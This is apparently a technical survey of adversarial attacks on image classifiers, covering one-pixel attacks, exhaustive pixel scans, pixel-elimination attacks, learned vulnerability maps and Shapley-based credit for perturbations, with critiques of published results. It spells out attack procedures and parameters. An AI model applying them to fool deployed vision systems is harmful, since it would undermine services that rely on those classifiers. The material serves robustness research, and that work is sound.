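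The ballot classifiers showed two of these signs. One ResNet-20's accuracy under the cross-entropy attack rose from 16.8% at a budget of 4/255 to 64.7% at 16/255. Another still had 100% accuracy when the attack could change every pixel completely. The absence of these signs is weaker evidence than their presence. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample showing that the list is not a sufficient test.

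A sensitivity map can look sensible and still be unreliable. Zhang and colleagues studied a defence that had become known partly for its gradients, which produced recognisable features of the target class. In their tests, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 61.8% under a standard set of attacks and about 11% under attacks adapted to the defence. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 47.9% and about 14%.

A quick way to check the gradient is to change a few pixels slightly, one at a time, and compare the change in the margin with what the gradient predicts. This catches gradients that are zero or wrong, but not gradients that are correct at the image itself and useless a short distance away. Detecting those requires moving the pixels as far as an attacker could.

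## Testing pixels one at a time

The most direct way to measure a pixel's vulnerability is to change its colour as much as an attacker could, leave the rest of the image alone, and record the classifier's output. This test needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works when gradients are missing, noisy or wrong.

Write x[p←v] for the image x with the colour v placed at position p, and m for the margin of the correct class. The test looks for the lowest margin that any colour can produce at that position:

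mₚ(x) = minᵥ m(x[p←v])

If mₚ is below zero, changing this pixel alone can flip the answer. The same tests also give two graded scores: how far the confidence in the correct class falls, and the smallest change of colour that flips the answer. In the four-pixel classifier, turning pixel c white lowers the confidence from 69% to 45% and flips the answer, and the smallest change that flips it is 0.4. The worst changes to a, b and d leave the confidence at 62%, 65% and 68%, so changing any one of these pixels alone cannot flip the answer.

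The margin is a safer score than the confidence, because the confidence can fall a long way without the answer changing. The margin also gives a usable map even when no single pixel flips the answer and a map of flips alone would be blank.

The share of vulnerable positions summarises a whole image:

share(x) = (number of positions with mₚ(x) < 0) / (height × width)

The share of vulnerable pixels is 1/4 for both four-pixel images. An average over many images should include those with no vulnerable pixels. Some authors leave these out, which gives a much larger average.

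### The one-pixel attack

Su and colleagues did not set out to find every vulnerable pixel. Their attack looks for one successful change, using only the confidences that the classifier returns. A candidate change consists of five numbers: a row, a column, and values for red, green and blue. To search among them, Su and colleagues used differential evolution, a method that keeps a population of candidates and builds new ones from the differences between old ones. It runs as follows:

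1. Create 400 random candidates, with positions spread evenly over the image and colour values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 128 and standard deviation 127.
2. Apply each candidate to its own copy of the image and record the confidence in the wrong class that the attacker wants. On ImageNet, the attack instead recorded the confidence in the correct class and tried to lower it.
3. For each candidate, pick three members of the population at random and combine them into a child: r₁ + 0.5 · (r₂ − r₃).
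4. Test the child, and keep whichever of the two does better, the child or the candidate it was made for.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for up to 100 rounds. Stop early if the confidence in the wanted class passes 50% or, on ImageNet, if the confidence in the correct class drops below 5%.

The paper prints a plus sign between r₂ and r₃. This must be a misprint, because the children's average position would then be twice the population's, and they would soon leave the image. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing vulnerable regions through diverse adversarial examples*, give the standard formula with the minus sign. The difference between r₂ and r₃ sets the size of the steps, which are large while the candidates are scattered and shrink as the candidates converge.

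Su and colleagues tested small images from two versions of the CIFAR-10 test set. The first, from the data science competition site Kaggle, includes rotated, blurred and otherwise damaged pictures. On this set they ran this search nine times per image, once for each wrong class, and counted the network as fooled if any run succeeded. On the original test set, they searched directly for any wrong answer.

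| Network | Kaggle images | Kaggle images, random changes | Original test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 68.7% | 49.7% | 22.6% |
| Network in Network | 72.9% | 41.7% | 35.2% |
| VGG16 | 63.5% | 15.6% | 31.4% |

The last column is the fairer measure, though most later accounts quote the first. The experiment on the Kaggle images included pictures that the network had already misclassified, and treated the network's answer as the correct label. Such pictures often lie close to the boundary between two classes, where a small change is enough to alter the network's answer. The experiment on the original set used only images that the network classified correctly. On ImageNet, the attack fooled AlexNet, a network from 2012, on 16.0% of 150 photographs. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the CIFAR-10 networks were only 85% to 88% accurate on the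 Kaggle images and AlexNet was 57% accurate.

The successful changes on CIFAR-10 were large, moving each colour value by an average of 123 to 145 out of 255. Some wrong classes were easier to produce than others. Cats were misclassified as dogs far more easily than as cars, and one picture of a dog could be misclassified as any of the other nine classes after a suitable change to one pixel.

The column of random changes comes closest in the paper to measuring how common vulnerable pixels are. If a fraction s of all combinations of position and colour flips the answer, then n random tests find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. The paper gives n as 100 in one sentence and 80,000 in another. The tests have an even chance of finding one if s is about 0.7% with n = 100, or about 0.0009% with n = 80,000. Random tests are still useful for measurement because the fraction that succeeds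 is an unbiased estimate of s, which an optimiser cannot provide.

### Why the winners do not make a map

A search that stops at its first success finds only one vulnerable pixel, and running it to the end hardly helps. Zhao, Huang and colleagues ran the one-pixel attack ten times on each of 1,000 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. For a ResNet-18, the ten runs together found an average of 1.3 different vulnerable pixels in each image where at least one run succeeded.

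The cause is the way the search improves. Once a few candidates do well, their children replace weaker candidates elsewhere, the differences between candidates shrink, and the whole population ends up refining almost the same change. This suits an attacker, who needs only one. To map more of the image, Zhao, Huang and colleagues changed the scoring so that candidates close to each other share their reward. Candidate i, whose raw score is Fᵢ, receives

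F′ᵢ = Fᵢ / Σⱼ max(0, 1 − dᵢⱼ/γ)

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the pixels of candidates i and j, and γ is 4 pixels for CIFAR-10. The sum includes the candidate itself, which counts as 1. Two candidates that lie 2 pixels apart therefore each have their score divided by 1.5. If both began with 0.9, they drop to 0.6, and a lone candidate elsewhere with a score of 0.7 now beats them.

One run of this search found an average of 37.3 vulnerable pixels in each image on which it could fool ResNet-18. It took 4.6 seconds, compared with 42 seconds for the ten ordinary runs. The two methods fooled the model on nearly the same proportion of images, 28.4% and 27.2%. The ordinary attack is therefore better suited to testing whether an image has a vulnerable pixel than to locating such pixels.

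The next table gives results of the new search for several networks. The last column is the average share of vulnerable positions, counting unaffected images as zero. It is the product of the previous two columns divided by the number of positions. PGD training and TRADES are two forms of adversarial training, both with a budget of 0.031 per pixel value.

| Network and images | Images with a vulnerable pixel | Vulnerable pixels in such an image | Average share over all images |
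|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 28.4% | 37.3 | 1.0% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 32.6% | 40.8 | 1.3% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 60.2% | 41.7 | 2.5% |
| ResNet-18, PGD training, CIFAR-10 | 14.0% | 29.0 | 0.4% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 9.7% | 17.8 | 0.2% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 10.7% | 21.6 | 0.005% |

Training against small changes to every pixel also reduced vulnerability to a large change in a single pixel. The true shares of vulnerable pixels are probably higher than reported in every row. The search keeps only 200 candidates on CIFAR-10 and 800 on ImageNet, so it cannot report more vulnerable pixels than that. It also pushes candidates apart, so it probably misses some vulnerable pixels in dense clusters.

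People sometimes make a heat map by running the ordinary attack on many images and marking the winning position in each. The map shows where the easiest pixel to find tends to be, so a pixel that is vulnerable in every image but never the easiest to find would score zero. Suppose an image has a patch of twelve neighbouring vulnerable pixels and, some distance away, a single vulnerable pixel that responds only to a narrow range of blues. Random candidates are more likely to land in the patch, and so are their children. If changes in the patch also lower the confidence more than changes to the single pixel do, the search will end in the patch almost every time.

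### The cost of a full scan

Testing every position avoids the optimiser's bias. A 32 by 32 image has 1,024 positions, and an 8-bit RGB pixel can take 256³, or about 16.8 million, colours, so testing every combination takes about 17.2 billion runs of the classifier. Zhao, Huang and colleagues report that their search tested ResNet-18 about 20,000 times in 4.6 seconds on one Tesla V100, a graphics processor from 2017. At that speed, a full scan of one small image would take roughly 45 days.

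Most of those tests are unnecessary. The smallest useful scan tries only the eight extreme colours, in which each of red, green and blue is either 0 or 255: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, magenta and cyan. That makes 8,192 tests, or about two seconds at the same speed. One run of the original attack may use about 40,000 tests, and Su and colleagues ran it nine times per image on CIFAR-10. The scan doesn't need to be repeated for different wrong classes, because every test returns the scores of all the classes.

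| Image | Positions | Eight extreme colours | All colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 1,568 (black and white only) | 200,704 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 8,192 | 17.2 billion |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 50,176 | 401,408 | 842 billion |

For ResNet-50, the published timings imply about 790 tests per second, so a scan of one photograph with the extreme colours would take about eight and a half minutes.

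For a linear classifier, testing the eight extreme colours is enough to find the worst colour for a pixel. With the other pixels fixed, the margin between two classes is a constant plus w_R·R + w_G·G + w_B·B. Each term is smallest when its colour value is 0 if the weight is positive, or the maximum if the weight is negative, so the margin is always lowest at one of the eight colours. With more than two classes, the margin is the lowest of several linear functions, one for each wrong class. Each of these functions is lowest at an extreme colour, so the margin is too.

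This guarantee does not hold for deep networks. For example, a network can use two ordinary units to compute a margin of 4·|v − 0.5| − 0.5 for a greyscale pixel with value v. Black and white both give a margin of 1.5, but mid-grey gives −0.5, and any value between 0.375 and 0.625 flips the answer. A scan that tries only extreme colours would miss this pixel. Every pixel that such a scan flags is vulnerable, but the number flagged is only a lower bound on the number of vulnerable pixels.

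The choice of colours can matter a lot. Zhao, Huang and colleagues also tried visiting every position in turn and searching for a harmful colour with ten candidates over four rounds. This took 40,960 tests per CIFAR-10 image and found, on average, 23.3 vulnerable pixels in each image on which it could fool ResNet-18. Their other search found 37.3 with half as many tests. The scan therefore missed more than a third of the vulnerable pixels, even though it visited all of them. Trying the eight extreme colours at each position would have taken a fifth as many tests as the scan.

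Small grey-scale images can be tested completely. In *AESOP*, Nam and Kil (2023) tried all 256 values at every pixel of the 10,000 MNIST test images, or about 2 billion tests for each of three networks. The first network misclassified only 0.22% of the original images, but changing one pixel could fool it on 2.16%. The values that caused misclassification at a pixel nearly always formed an unbroken run. More than 99% of runs covered at least five neighbouring values, and they suggest that the attack works once the value passes some threshold. Testing only black and white would find every run that reaches either end of the range but miss those in the middle.

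Because of these runs, a scan can skip values. Testing every tenth value and leaving out the border of the image cut the scan of the first network to a tenth of the time and still found 99.1% of the attacks. Skipping positions worked less well. Vulnerable pixels also tend to be next to each other, and from the lengths of their runs Nam and Kil estimated that testing every second pixel in both directions would find 94.5%. But when they skipped every second pixel in only one direction, they found only 89.4%. The estimate was too high because the scan still misses a horizontal run of two pixels if it skips that row. A map needs a score at every position anyway, so it is better to save time by skipping colour values.

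For colour images, scanning in stages is a reasonable compromise. The first stage tests the eight extreme colours at every position. The second tests a finer set of colours at the positions where the margin fell furthest without reaching zero. With five levels per channel, the finer set has 125 colours, and testing them at all 1,024 positions would take only 128,000 tests, or about half a minute. For a larger image, one can instead test the finer set at a random sample of the positions where no extreme colour succeeded, and use the results to estimate how many vulnerable pixels the scan missed.

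To find the smallest harmful change at a flagged pixel, the measurer runs a binary search on t, the largest change allowed to any colour value. Each round tests the eight corners of the box of colours within t of the original and halves the interval that contains the threshold. With 256 levels, this takes eight rounds, or 64 more tests per pixel. The answer is exact to within one level for a linear classifier, but only an upper limit for a deep network, where a smaller change inside the box may also work.

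None of these scans detects pixels that do harm only in combination, like pixel b in the dense attack on the four-pixel classifier. A 32 by 32 image has 523,776 pairs of positions, and testing each pair with every combination of two extreme colours takes 33.5 million runs, or about two hours. For three or more pixels, testing every combination soon becomes impractical, so ruling out an attack requires a proof.

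### Searches that need fewer tests

Several newer attacks need far fewer queries than differential evolution. *One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs* (Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, 2023) introduces OPPSLA, a tool that does most of the searching in advance. It starts with an unfinished attack program and uses training images to fill in conditions that suit a particular classifier. The finished program then attacks new images, often with a tenth of the queries that earlier attacks needed, and it also works on other classifiers.

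With an attack that needs a tenth of the tests, a researcher can check about ten times as many images for a vulnerable pixel, but the number of tests for a complete map does not fall tenfold. The attack saves tests by trying promising changes first and stopping when one succeeds. A complete map also needs scores for the pixels where no change succeeds, and getting those scores means trying every colour. Showing that an image has no vulnerable pixel also takes a full scan.

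Still, testing pixels in a good order helps when the image is large and time is short. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests pixels one by one in an order of priority taken from a surrogate, a model that stands in for the one under attack. Someone who has the classifier's weights can instead rank pixels by its gradient multiplied by how far each pixel can change. Scanning the top 5,000 positions in a 224 by 224 photograph would take 40,000 tests, a tenth of the full number. The map should leave the remaining positions blank, because a score of zero would present them as safe when the only evidence for that is the ranking the scan was meant to check.

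Other methods are faster but somewhat less general. According to Morshed and colleagues, the RISOPA attack runs up to 57 times faster than differential evolution by adding gradient information, but it needs partial access to the model. Another attack, OPA4HR, roughly halves the number of queries on high-resolution images. Both figures describe how quickly an attack finds a successful change, so they apply to testing whether an image is vulnerable, not to mapping the vulnerability of each pixel.

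### How much the published studies cover

Morshed and colleagues reviewed research on one-pixel attacks published between October 2017 and February 2026. They searched three databases, found 282 unique records, and kept 32 studies. They rated 28 as reproducible and the other four as partly reproducible, but only two of the 32 came with complete code. Most of the studies used small, simple images, mainly from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the reviewers rated only four as using highly diverse data.

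Most of the studies report the attack success rate, fewer report the change in confidence, and only a small number report the running time or the number of queries. Their datasets, networks and search settings also differ, so the review warns against using the published success rates to rank the methods. Even with much the same attack on correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, Su and colleagues fooled their version of VGG16 31.4% of the time, while Zhao, Huang and colleagues fooled theirs about 60% of the time.

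The review repeats the field's best-known comparison, a success rate of up to 68% on CIFAR-10 against about 16% on ImageNet, and attributes the drop to larger and richer images. The evidence for that explanation is weak. The 68% comes from the Kaggle images, some of which were misclassified before the attack, and the rates on the original test set were 23% to 35%. Su and colleagues also used the same number of tests on ImageNet, although each image had 50 times as many positions to search, so some of the difference may come from too short a search. Scanning the same photographs with the eight extreme colours would help show whether it does.

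Figures in the review need checking against the original studies. The review lists Nam and Kil's scan as a defence with a detection rate above 99%, but that number is the share of possible attacks that their shortened scan finds, not a measure of how well anything recognises an attacked image. The reference for another attack's 80% success rate leads to a library's page about a citation database.

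The largest gap is that none of the 32 studies compared how vulnerable vision transformers and convolutional networks are to one-pixel changes. Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and process each patch as a unit. Morshed and colleagues suggest that spreading a pixel's influence over a whole patch might weaken the attack. The existing scanning method could make the comparison, because it uses only the classifier's outputs and takes 401,408 tests for a 224 by 224 photograph with either type of network.

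## Finding which pixels an image-wide attack depends on

A dense attack such as PGD changes nearly every pixel, but many of the changes do little, so the problem is to find the ones that matter most. Zhao and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images with PGD and then restored a random half of the pixels to their original values. The classifier still labelled only 7.7% of the images correctly, compared with 3.0% under the full attack. When they instead kept only the changes to the half of the pixels that their method rated least vulnerable, accuracy rose to 38.9%.

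When an attack can change each pixel value only up to a fixed limit, the size of a change is a poor guide to which pixels the attack depends on, because the attack pushes most values as far as the limit allows. *GreedyPixel* reports that in 1,000 images attacked with AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, 70.43% of the changes were exactly at the limit. These changes would all tie for first in a ranking by size.

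### Eliminating pixels until the attack fails

Carlini and Wagner built an attack that changes as few pixels as it can, and it works by elimination. It begins with permission to change every pixel and loses that permission one pixel at a time:

1. Run an L2 attack on the pixels that may still change. This attack looks for the shortest perturbation δ, in Euclidean length, that produces a chosen wrong class.
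2. Compute the gradient g of the attack's objective f at the attacked image. The objective is the highest score of any other class minus the score of the wanted class, so it falls to zero when the attack succeeds.
3. Multiply each pixel's gradient by its change. The product estimates how much of the fall in f came from that pixel.
4. Restore the pixel that contributed least, and freeze it.
5. Repeat until the L2 attack fails.

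The paper's formula freezes the pixel with the smallest product g·δ. A useful change makes f fall, so its product is negative, and the formula taken literally would freeze the most useful pixel first. A pixel's contribution therefore has to be −g·δ.

The four-pixel classifier, with its margin of 0.8, shows the procedure at work.

| Round | Change to a | Change to b | Change to c | Change to d | Pixel with the smallest contribution |
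|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10 | −0.10 | +0.20 | −0.01 | d (0.001) |
| 2 | −0.10 | −0.10 | +0.20 | frozen | b (0.1) |
| 3 | −0.10 | frozen | +0.25 | frozen | a (0.3) |
| 4 | frozen | frozen | +0.40 | frozen | c (0.8) |

After round 4 no pixel is left, so the attack depends on c alone, which matches the result of the single-pixel test. In round 2, pixels a and b both move by 0.1, so ranking them by size of change cannot separate them, yet a removes three times as much of the margin. Carlini and Wagner tried that simpler rule, freezing the pixel with the smallest change, and ended with 1.5 times as many changed pixels. They did not report results for freezing pixels at random.

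They describe the surviving set as minimal but possibly not minimum, which means that no pixel can be removed from it but a smaller set may exist. Suppose an attacker must reduce a margin by 1.0. Pixels p and q each have a weight of 2 and can change by at most 0.4, so each can reduce the margin by 0.8. Pixel r has a weight of 1.2 and can change by up to 1, so it is enough on its own. The L2 attack changes pixels with larger weights more, and in the first round r contributes only 0.15, against 0.42 each for p and q. The procedure therefore freezes r and ends with both p and q, although r alone would have been enough.

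The attack needed to change an average of 16 pixels on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10 to produce a randomly chosen wrong class. The Jacobian saliency attack needed 56 and 58 on the same networks. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier with 299 by 299 pixel inputs, the average was 410 pixels, or about 0.5% of the image. The attack reached the target class every time.

Each round searches for a new perturbation, so the remaining pixels can change more to make up for the frozen ones, as c does in the table. The final changes are often large enough to see. Some attack can succeed by changing only the surviving pixels, but the original, smaller changes to those pixels might fail on their own, so these small sets don't necessarily show which pixels the original dense attack depended on.

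To study a given perturbation without changing it, one can do steps 2 and 3 just once. A single backward pass at the attacked image gives every pixel's estimated contribution. For the four-pixel classifier, these estimates are exactly the amounts that each pixel removed in the dense attack. In a deep network, they only approximate the effect of restoring each pixel, since the gradient may change as the pixel is restored.

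### Learning a map from many attacks

Elimination has to attack every image many times. Zhao and colleagues instead train a second network once, and it then produces a vulnerability map for each new image in a single pass. They published an early version of the method in 2020 and later a revised one, *Learning to Attack with Fewer Pixels* (Zhao, Nguyen and colleagues). The second network takes the original image and returns one score per pixel, and a softmax over the whole image turns these scores into probabilities θ.

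Training needs a way to turn the map into a choice of pixels. The method makes M draws from these probabilities, where M is a fraction β of the number of pixels, rounded up. Every pixel that comes up at least once keeps the attack's change, and the others return to their original values:

X_adv = X + Z · (X_s − X)

Here X is the original image, X_s is the image after the full dense attack, and Z is 1 at each selected pixel and 0 elsewhere.

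The same pixel can be drawn more than once, so β is the largest share of pixels that the method can select. A pixel with probability θ has a 1 − (1 − θ)ᴹ chance of being selected in M draws. With β = 0.3, an MNIST digit gets 236 draws. If the map were flat, each pixel would have a 26% chance of being selected, and the draws would pick about 204 different pixels. A pixel with a probability of 0.01, about eight times the flat value, has a 91% chance.

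Random draws cause a difficulty for training. A slight change in the map usually leaves the selected pixels the same, so the gradient with respect to the map is zero almost everywhere. The method therefore replaces each draw with a smooth imitation, known as the Concrete distribution:

ũᵢ = exp((log θᵢ + γᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log θⱼ + γⱼ)/τ)

The γ values are random noise from the Gumbel distribution. The formula gives every pixel a positive weight, and the weights add up to 1, whereas picking the pixel with the largest log θ + γ would be an exact draw from the map. A lower temperature τ concentrates the weight on fewer pixels. Each pixel's entry in Z is the largest weight it received in any of the M draws, so in training a pixel may receive only part of the attack's change. Both versions of the paper print the logarithm of θ + γ, which must be a mistake, because negative noise can make θ + γ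 negative, and the logarithm would then not exist.

The training goal is to maximise the mutual information between the partly attacked image and the label that the full attack produces. This is the amount by which seeing the partly attacked image reduces uncertainty about that label:

I(y_s ; X_adv) = H(y_s) − H(y_s | X_adv)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term depends only on the full attack, so the map can't affect it. With the classifier's confidences as the probabilities, maximising the rest means maximising the average of

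Σₖ p(k | X_s) · log p(k | X_adv)

over the training images, where k runs over the classes. The negative of this sum is the cross-entropy between the classifier's two predictions. The training therefore looks for pixels that make the partly attacked image get the same answer as the fully attacked one.

The map therefore depends on which wrong answer the attack produces. Suppose PGD makes a classifier label a "4" as a "9" with 90% confidence, leaving 5% each for "4" and "7". A selection of pixels that reproduces these confidences has a cross-entropy of 0.39. A selection that yields "7" with 90% confidence also fools the classifier, but its cross-entropy is 2.85, so training favors the first selection.

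The second network receives only the original image, not the perturbation, so it gives the same map for two runs of PGD that change the image quite differently. It can therefore do well only by finding pixels that matter in most runs.

#### How much of the attack the selected pixels keep

The revised version tested the method on a LeNet for MNIST, two ResNets for CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-169 for ImageNet. The dense attacks were PGD, AutoAttack and BIM, an earlier attack that also takes repeated gradient steps. The budgets were 0.3 for MNIST and 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and each full attack brought accuracy to zero. With β = 0.3, accuracy stayed near zero in most cases. With BIM, accuracy was 0.0% on the smaller ResNet and on 1,000 ImageNet images, and 0.4% on the larger ResNet. The reduced attacks were also harder to detect.

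The method does not seem to have simply picked the largest changes. For AutoAttack on the larger ResNet, keeping 30% of the changes reduced the perturbation's L2 length from 1.27 to 0.70, the same length it would have if all the changes were equal in size (1.27 × √0.3).

The early version, unlike the revised one, compared the map with a random choice of pixels. The table shows its results for β = 0.3 as the share of attacked images that the classifier still labelled correctly. FGSM is the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues.

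| Images and attack | All changes | Most vulnerable pixels | Random pixels | Least vulnerable pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD | 0.6% | 2.5% | 82.4% | 97.2% |
| MNIST, FGSM | 7.7% | 10.0% | 83.1% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 3.0% | 16.7% | 51.4% | 81.8% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 15.8% | 39.7% | 44.5% | 72.1% |

On MNIST the map clearly does much better than random pixels. For FGSM on CIFAR-10 it beats them by less than five percentage points, although it does identify pixels that matter little. The comparison also depends on β. With β = 0.5, PGD on CIFAR-10 left 3.2% accuracy with the map and 7.7% with random pixels, so an attack still working after losing half its changes is weak evidence for a map.

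For PGD on CIFAR-10 with β = 0.3, accuracy under attack was 16.7% in the early version and 0.2% in the revised one. The two versions used different classifiers and different map-making networks, so the finding that 30% of the changes are enough is a result for particular networks.

Zhao and colleagues did not test selecting the largest changes, but they compared the sizes of the changes in the most and least vulnerable halves of the image by dividing the L2 size by the number of changed pixels. For PGD, the sizes were equal in the two halves, at 0.0125 on MNIST and 0.0003 on CIFAR-10, so the map's advantage came from the positions of the pixels. Ranking PGD's changes by gradient times change would be a useful comparison because it needs no training, but neither version reports how close that ranking comes to the learned map.

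#### What the learned maps look like

The revised version shows two images attacked with PGD, a "4" misclassified as a "9" and a photograph of a dog misclassified as a deer. In both cases, the changes cover the whole image and look like noise, but 10% of them were enough to cause the same misclassification. On the digit, the map highlights where a person would alter a "4" to make it a "9". On the dog, Zhao and colleagues see "fake" antlers in the pattern.

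The digit is more convincing than the antlers because the early version has a similar case, in which a "3" became a "9" and the hottest pixels lay in the gap of the upper loop. The antlers are an interpretation of one image by people who already knew that the classifier had answered "deer". A direct test would be to restore only the pixels in the supposed antlers, see whether the answer returns to "dog", and repeat this with an equally large group of pixels elsewhere.

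### Sharing out the credit

Knowing that a set of pixels is sufficient for an attack tells us little about how those pixels work together. Suppose an attack darkens two pixels, p and q, and the classifier reacts only when both are dark, because together they complete a line. The margin is 1.0 with neither change or only one, and −0.5 with both. Darkening either pixel alone therefore has no effect, and restoring either one after the attack undoes all of the damage.

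The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the total damage between the pixels. A pixel's value is the average of what its change adds, over every order in which the attack could make its changes:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( z(S ∪ {i}) − z(S) )

Here n is the number of changed pixels, S runs over all sets of changed pixels that leave out pixel i, and z(S) is the fall in the margin when only the changes in S are present. In the example, p adds nothing if it changes first and 1.5 if it changes second, so its value is the average, 0.75. By symmetry q also gets 0.75, and the two values add up to the whole fall of 1.5. The values always add up in this way, which single-pixel tests do not guarantee.

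The second row of the next table is the opposite case, in which either change alone is enough to do all the damage.

| How p and q work | Effect of changing p alone | Effect of restoring p alone | Shapley value of p | Interaction of p and q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only together | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 | +1.5 |
| Either is enough | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 | −1.5 |

The Shapley value is the same in both rows, so a map of Shapley values cannot show whether two pixels must be changed together or can replace each other. The interaction in the last column distinguishes the two cases. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Wang, Ren et al., 2020) defines it as the Shapley value of the two changes treated as a single unit, minus the Shapley value of each when the other is always absent. This is 1.5 − (0 + 0) for the first row and 1.5 − (1.5 + 1.5) for the second.

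They also prove a shortcut for the average interaction over all pairs:

average interaction = 1/(n − 1) × average over i of [ z(all) − z(all but i) − z(i alone) + z(none) ]

The first two terms measure the effect of restoring pixel i, and the last two measure the effect of changing it alone. Computing the formula for all n pixels takes only 2n + 2 runs of the classifier, or 2,050 for a CIFAR-10 image. The result shows how far the two single-pixel tests disagree, though an average near zero can also come from strong positive and negative interactions that cancel out.

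Interactions between larger groups are harder to define. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, give the example of two pixels that contribute nothing directly but form a curve together. Their formula takes the value of the group as a unit and subtracts the pixels' ordinary Shapley values, which already include the pixels' joint effect. For p and q that gives 1.5 − (0.75 + 0.75) = 0. If three pixels must all change to remove 1.5, any two of them score 0.75 − (0.5 + 0.5) = −0.25, although in the paper a negative score means conflict. Subtracting the values each pixel has when the rest of the group is absent, as in the formula for pairs, avoids the problem.

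The 2021 paper uses these scores to split perturbations into components, repeatedly merging neighbouring blocks of pixels whose score is large, whether positive or negative. The components did not match visual concepts. In one portrait, a single component covered the neck, the hair and other regions with no obvious meaning. This is modest evidence because of the problem with the formula, but it is a reason to be careful with explanations such as the one about the antlers.

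#### The cost of exact values

An exact Shapley value for one pixel requires a sum over every subset of the other pixels, and the number of subsets doubles with each added pixel. Wang and colleagues approximate it by cutting each pixel's change into K equal slices, applying random collections of slices, and multiplying the gradient at each partly attacked image by the change. Each backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel, so the method takes n·K·T passes, where n is the number of pixels and T is the number of random collections of each possible size. They also treat each block of 4 by 4 pixels as one unit, which reduces n to 3,136 for a 224 by 224 photograph. Even with K and T both set to 1, the calculation then takes 3,136 passes. Multiplying the gradient by the change at the fully attacked image takes one pass, but it measures each pixel only with all the other changes in place.

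The same paper also identifies which regions an attack needs to change to keep its perturbation small. It divides the image into 8 by 8 regions and runs a new attack for each sampled set of regions, changing only the pixels in that set. A region's Shapley value then measures how much the perturbation shrinks when the attack can change that region. No attack is possible when every region is off limits, so the researchers add a narrow border around the image that the attack may always change.

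For L2 attacks, the important regions were mostly those with the largest changes. For L-infinity attacks they usually were not. In one portrait, the changes were spread evenly over the picture, but the important regions were mainly on the face. Selecting the largest changes is therefore a reasonable shortcut for finding the important regions of L2 attacks, but a bad one for L-infinity attacks. The paper makes this comparison by eye on example images, and does not test whether an attack limited to the top regions does better than one limited to random regions.

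### Ranking pixels before the attack

Some recent methods rank the pixels before attacking them. GreedyPixel ranks them by the gradient of the margin, summing its absolute values over the three colours. It then visits the pixels in that order, tries all eight ways of moving red, green and blue up or down by the full budget at each one, and keeps the best if it lowers the margin. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 4/255 and a ranking from the target classifier's own gradient, attacking the top 10% of pixels fooled the classifier on 50.3% of images, the top 30% on 90.3% and the top 50% on 98.6%.

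*GreedyPixel* also includes a random pixel order as a baseline. The next table gives the results with at most 20,000 runs of the classifier per image. This limit lets the attack visit every CIFAR-10 pixel more than twice, but only 2,500 of the 50,176 pixels in an ImageNet photograph.

| Source of the order | CIFAR-10: success rate | CIFAR-10: average runs | ImageNet: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
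| Target classifier's gradient | 100% | 1,510 | 86.1% |
| Gradients of other classifiers | 100% | 1,997 to 2,052 | 57.6% to 60.0% |
| Random | 100% | 2,220 | 54.9% |

The target's own gradient finds useful pixels much faster than a random order does. A map from another classifier is only slightly better than a random order, and most of the attack's success in that setting comes from the search at each pixel. The method is not compared with the largest changes, and such a comparison would make little sense because every candidate changes all three colours by the full budget.

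In *DDSA*, Hu, Meng and colleagues (2026) choose pixels with Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies that average by the difference between the two images. They keep the pixels that score above a threshold and attack only those. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, PGD with 60 steps succeeded on 99.87% of images when it could change every pixel and 98.64% when it could change only 40% of them. With 10 steps the rate fell from 98.77% to 93.96%, and with one-step FGSM it fell from 84.36% to 76.06%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey-scale pictures of clothes, the rate for 60 steps fell from 89.11% to 83.11%.

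The 98% figure is weaker evidence for the map than it looks. PGD searches again inside the selected area, so it can compensate there for the pixels it may not change, and more steps make this more likely. Hu and colleagues do not state the budget, which strongly affects how many pixels are enough. They compared their selection with random pixels only by the classifier's loss, which was higher for their selection at every size of area. They give no success rate for random pixels, and a higher loss need not mean more wrong answers. They also did not test selecting the pixels with the largest changes.

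Integrated Gradients is also an explanation method, so it can overlook pixels that an attack could use. If the blank image is black, every black pixel gets a score of zero because it matches the blank image, even though an attacker can still brighten it. This may be one reason for the larger loss on Fashion-MNIST, where much of the background is black.

### Why a map belongs to one attack

The pixels an attack changes can depend heavily on whether it must produce a particular class. On Inception v3, Carlini and Wagner's attack changed an average of 48 pixels when any wrong class would do, and 5,200 when it had to produce the class hardest to reach. The type of limit on the change also matters, because an L2 attack can concentrate its change in a few places, while an L-infinity attack gains nothing from this.

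Wang and colleagues prove that attacks with many steps produce larger interactions between pixels, on average, than one-step attacks of roughly equal size. Each step responds to the changes already made, so changing a pixel may help the attack only in combination with the other changes. A map from such an attack describes one particular combination, and the pixels it ranks highest may have no effect in a different one.

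The same combination may also fail on a different classifier. Wang and colleagues made perturbations of equal L2 size on ResNets and transferred them to DenseNets, and vice versa. Perturbations with larger interactions did less damage to the second network. Wang and colleagues interpret strong interactions as a sign that the attack is overfitted to the first network. GreedyPixel's small gain from other classifiers' gradients is consistent with this interpretation, though it concerns the ranking of pixels and not the perturbation itself.

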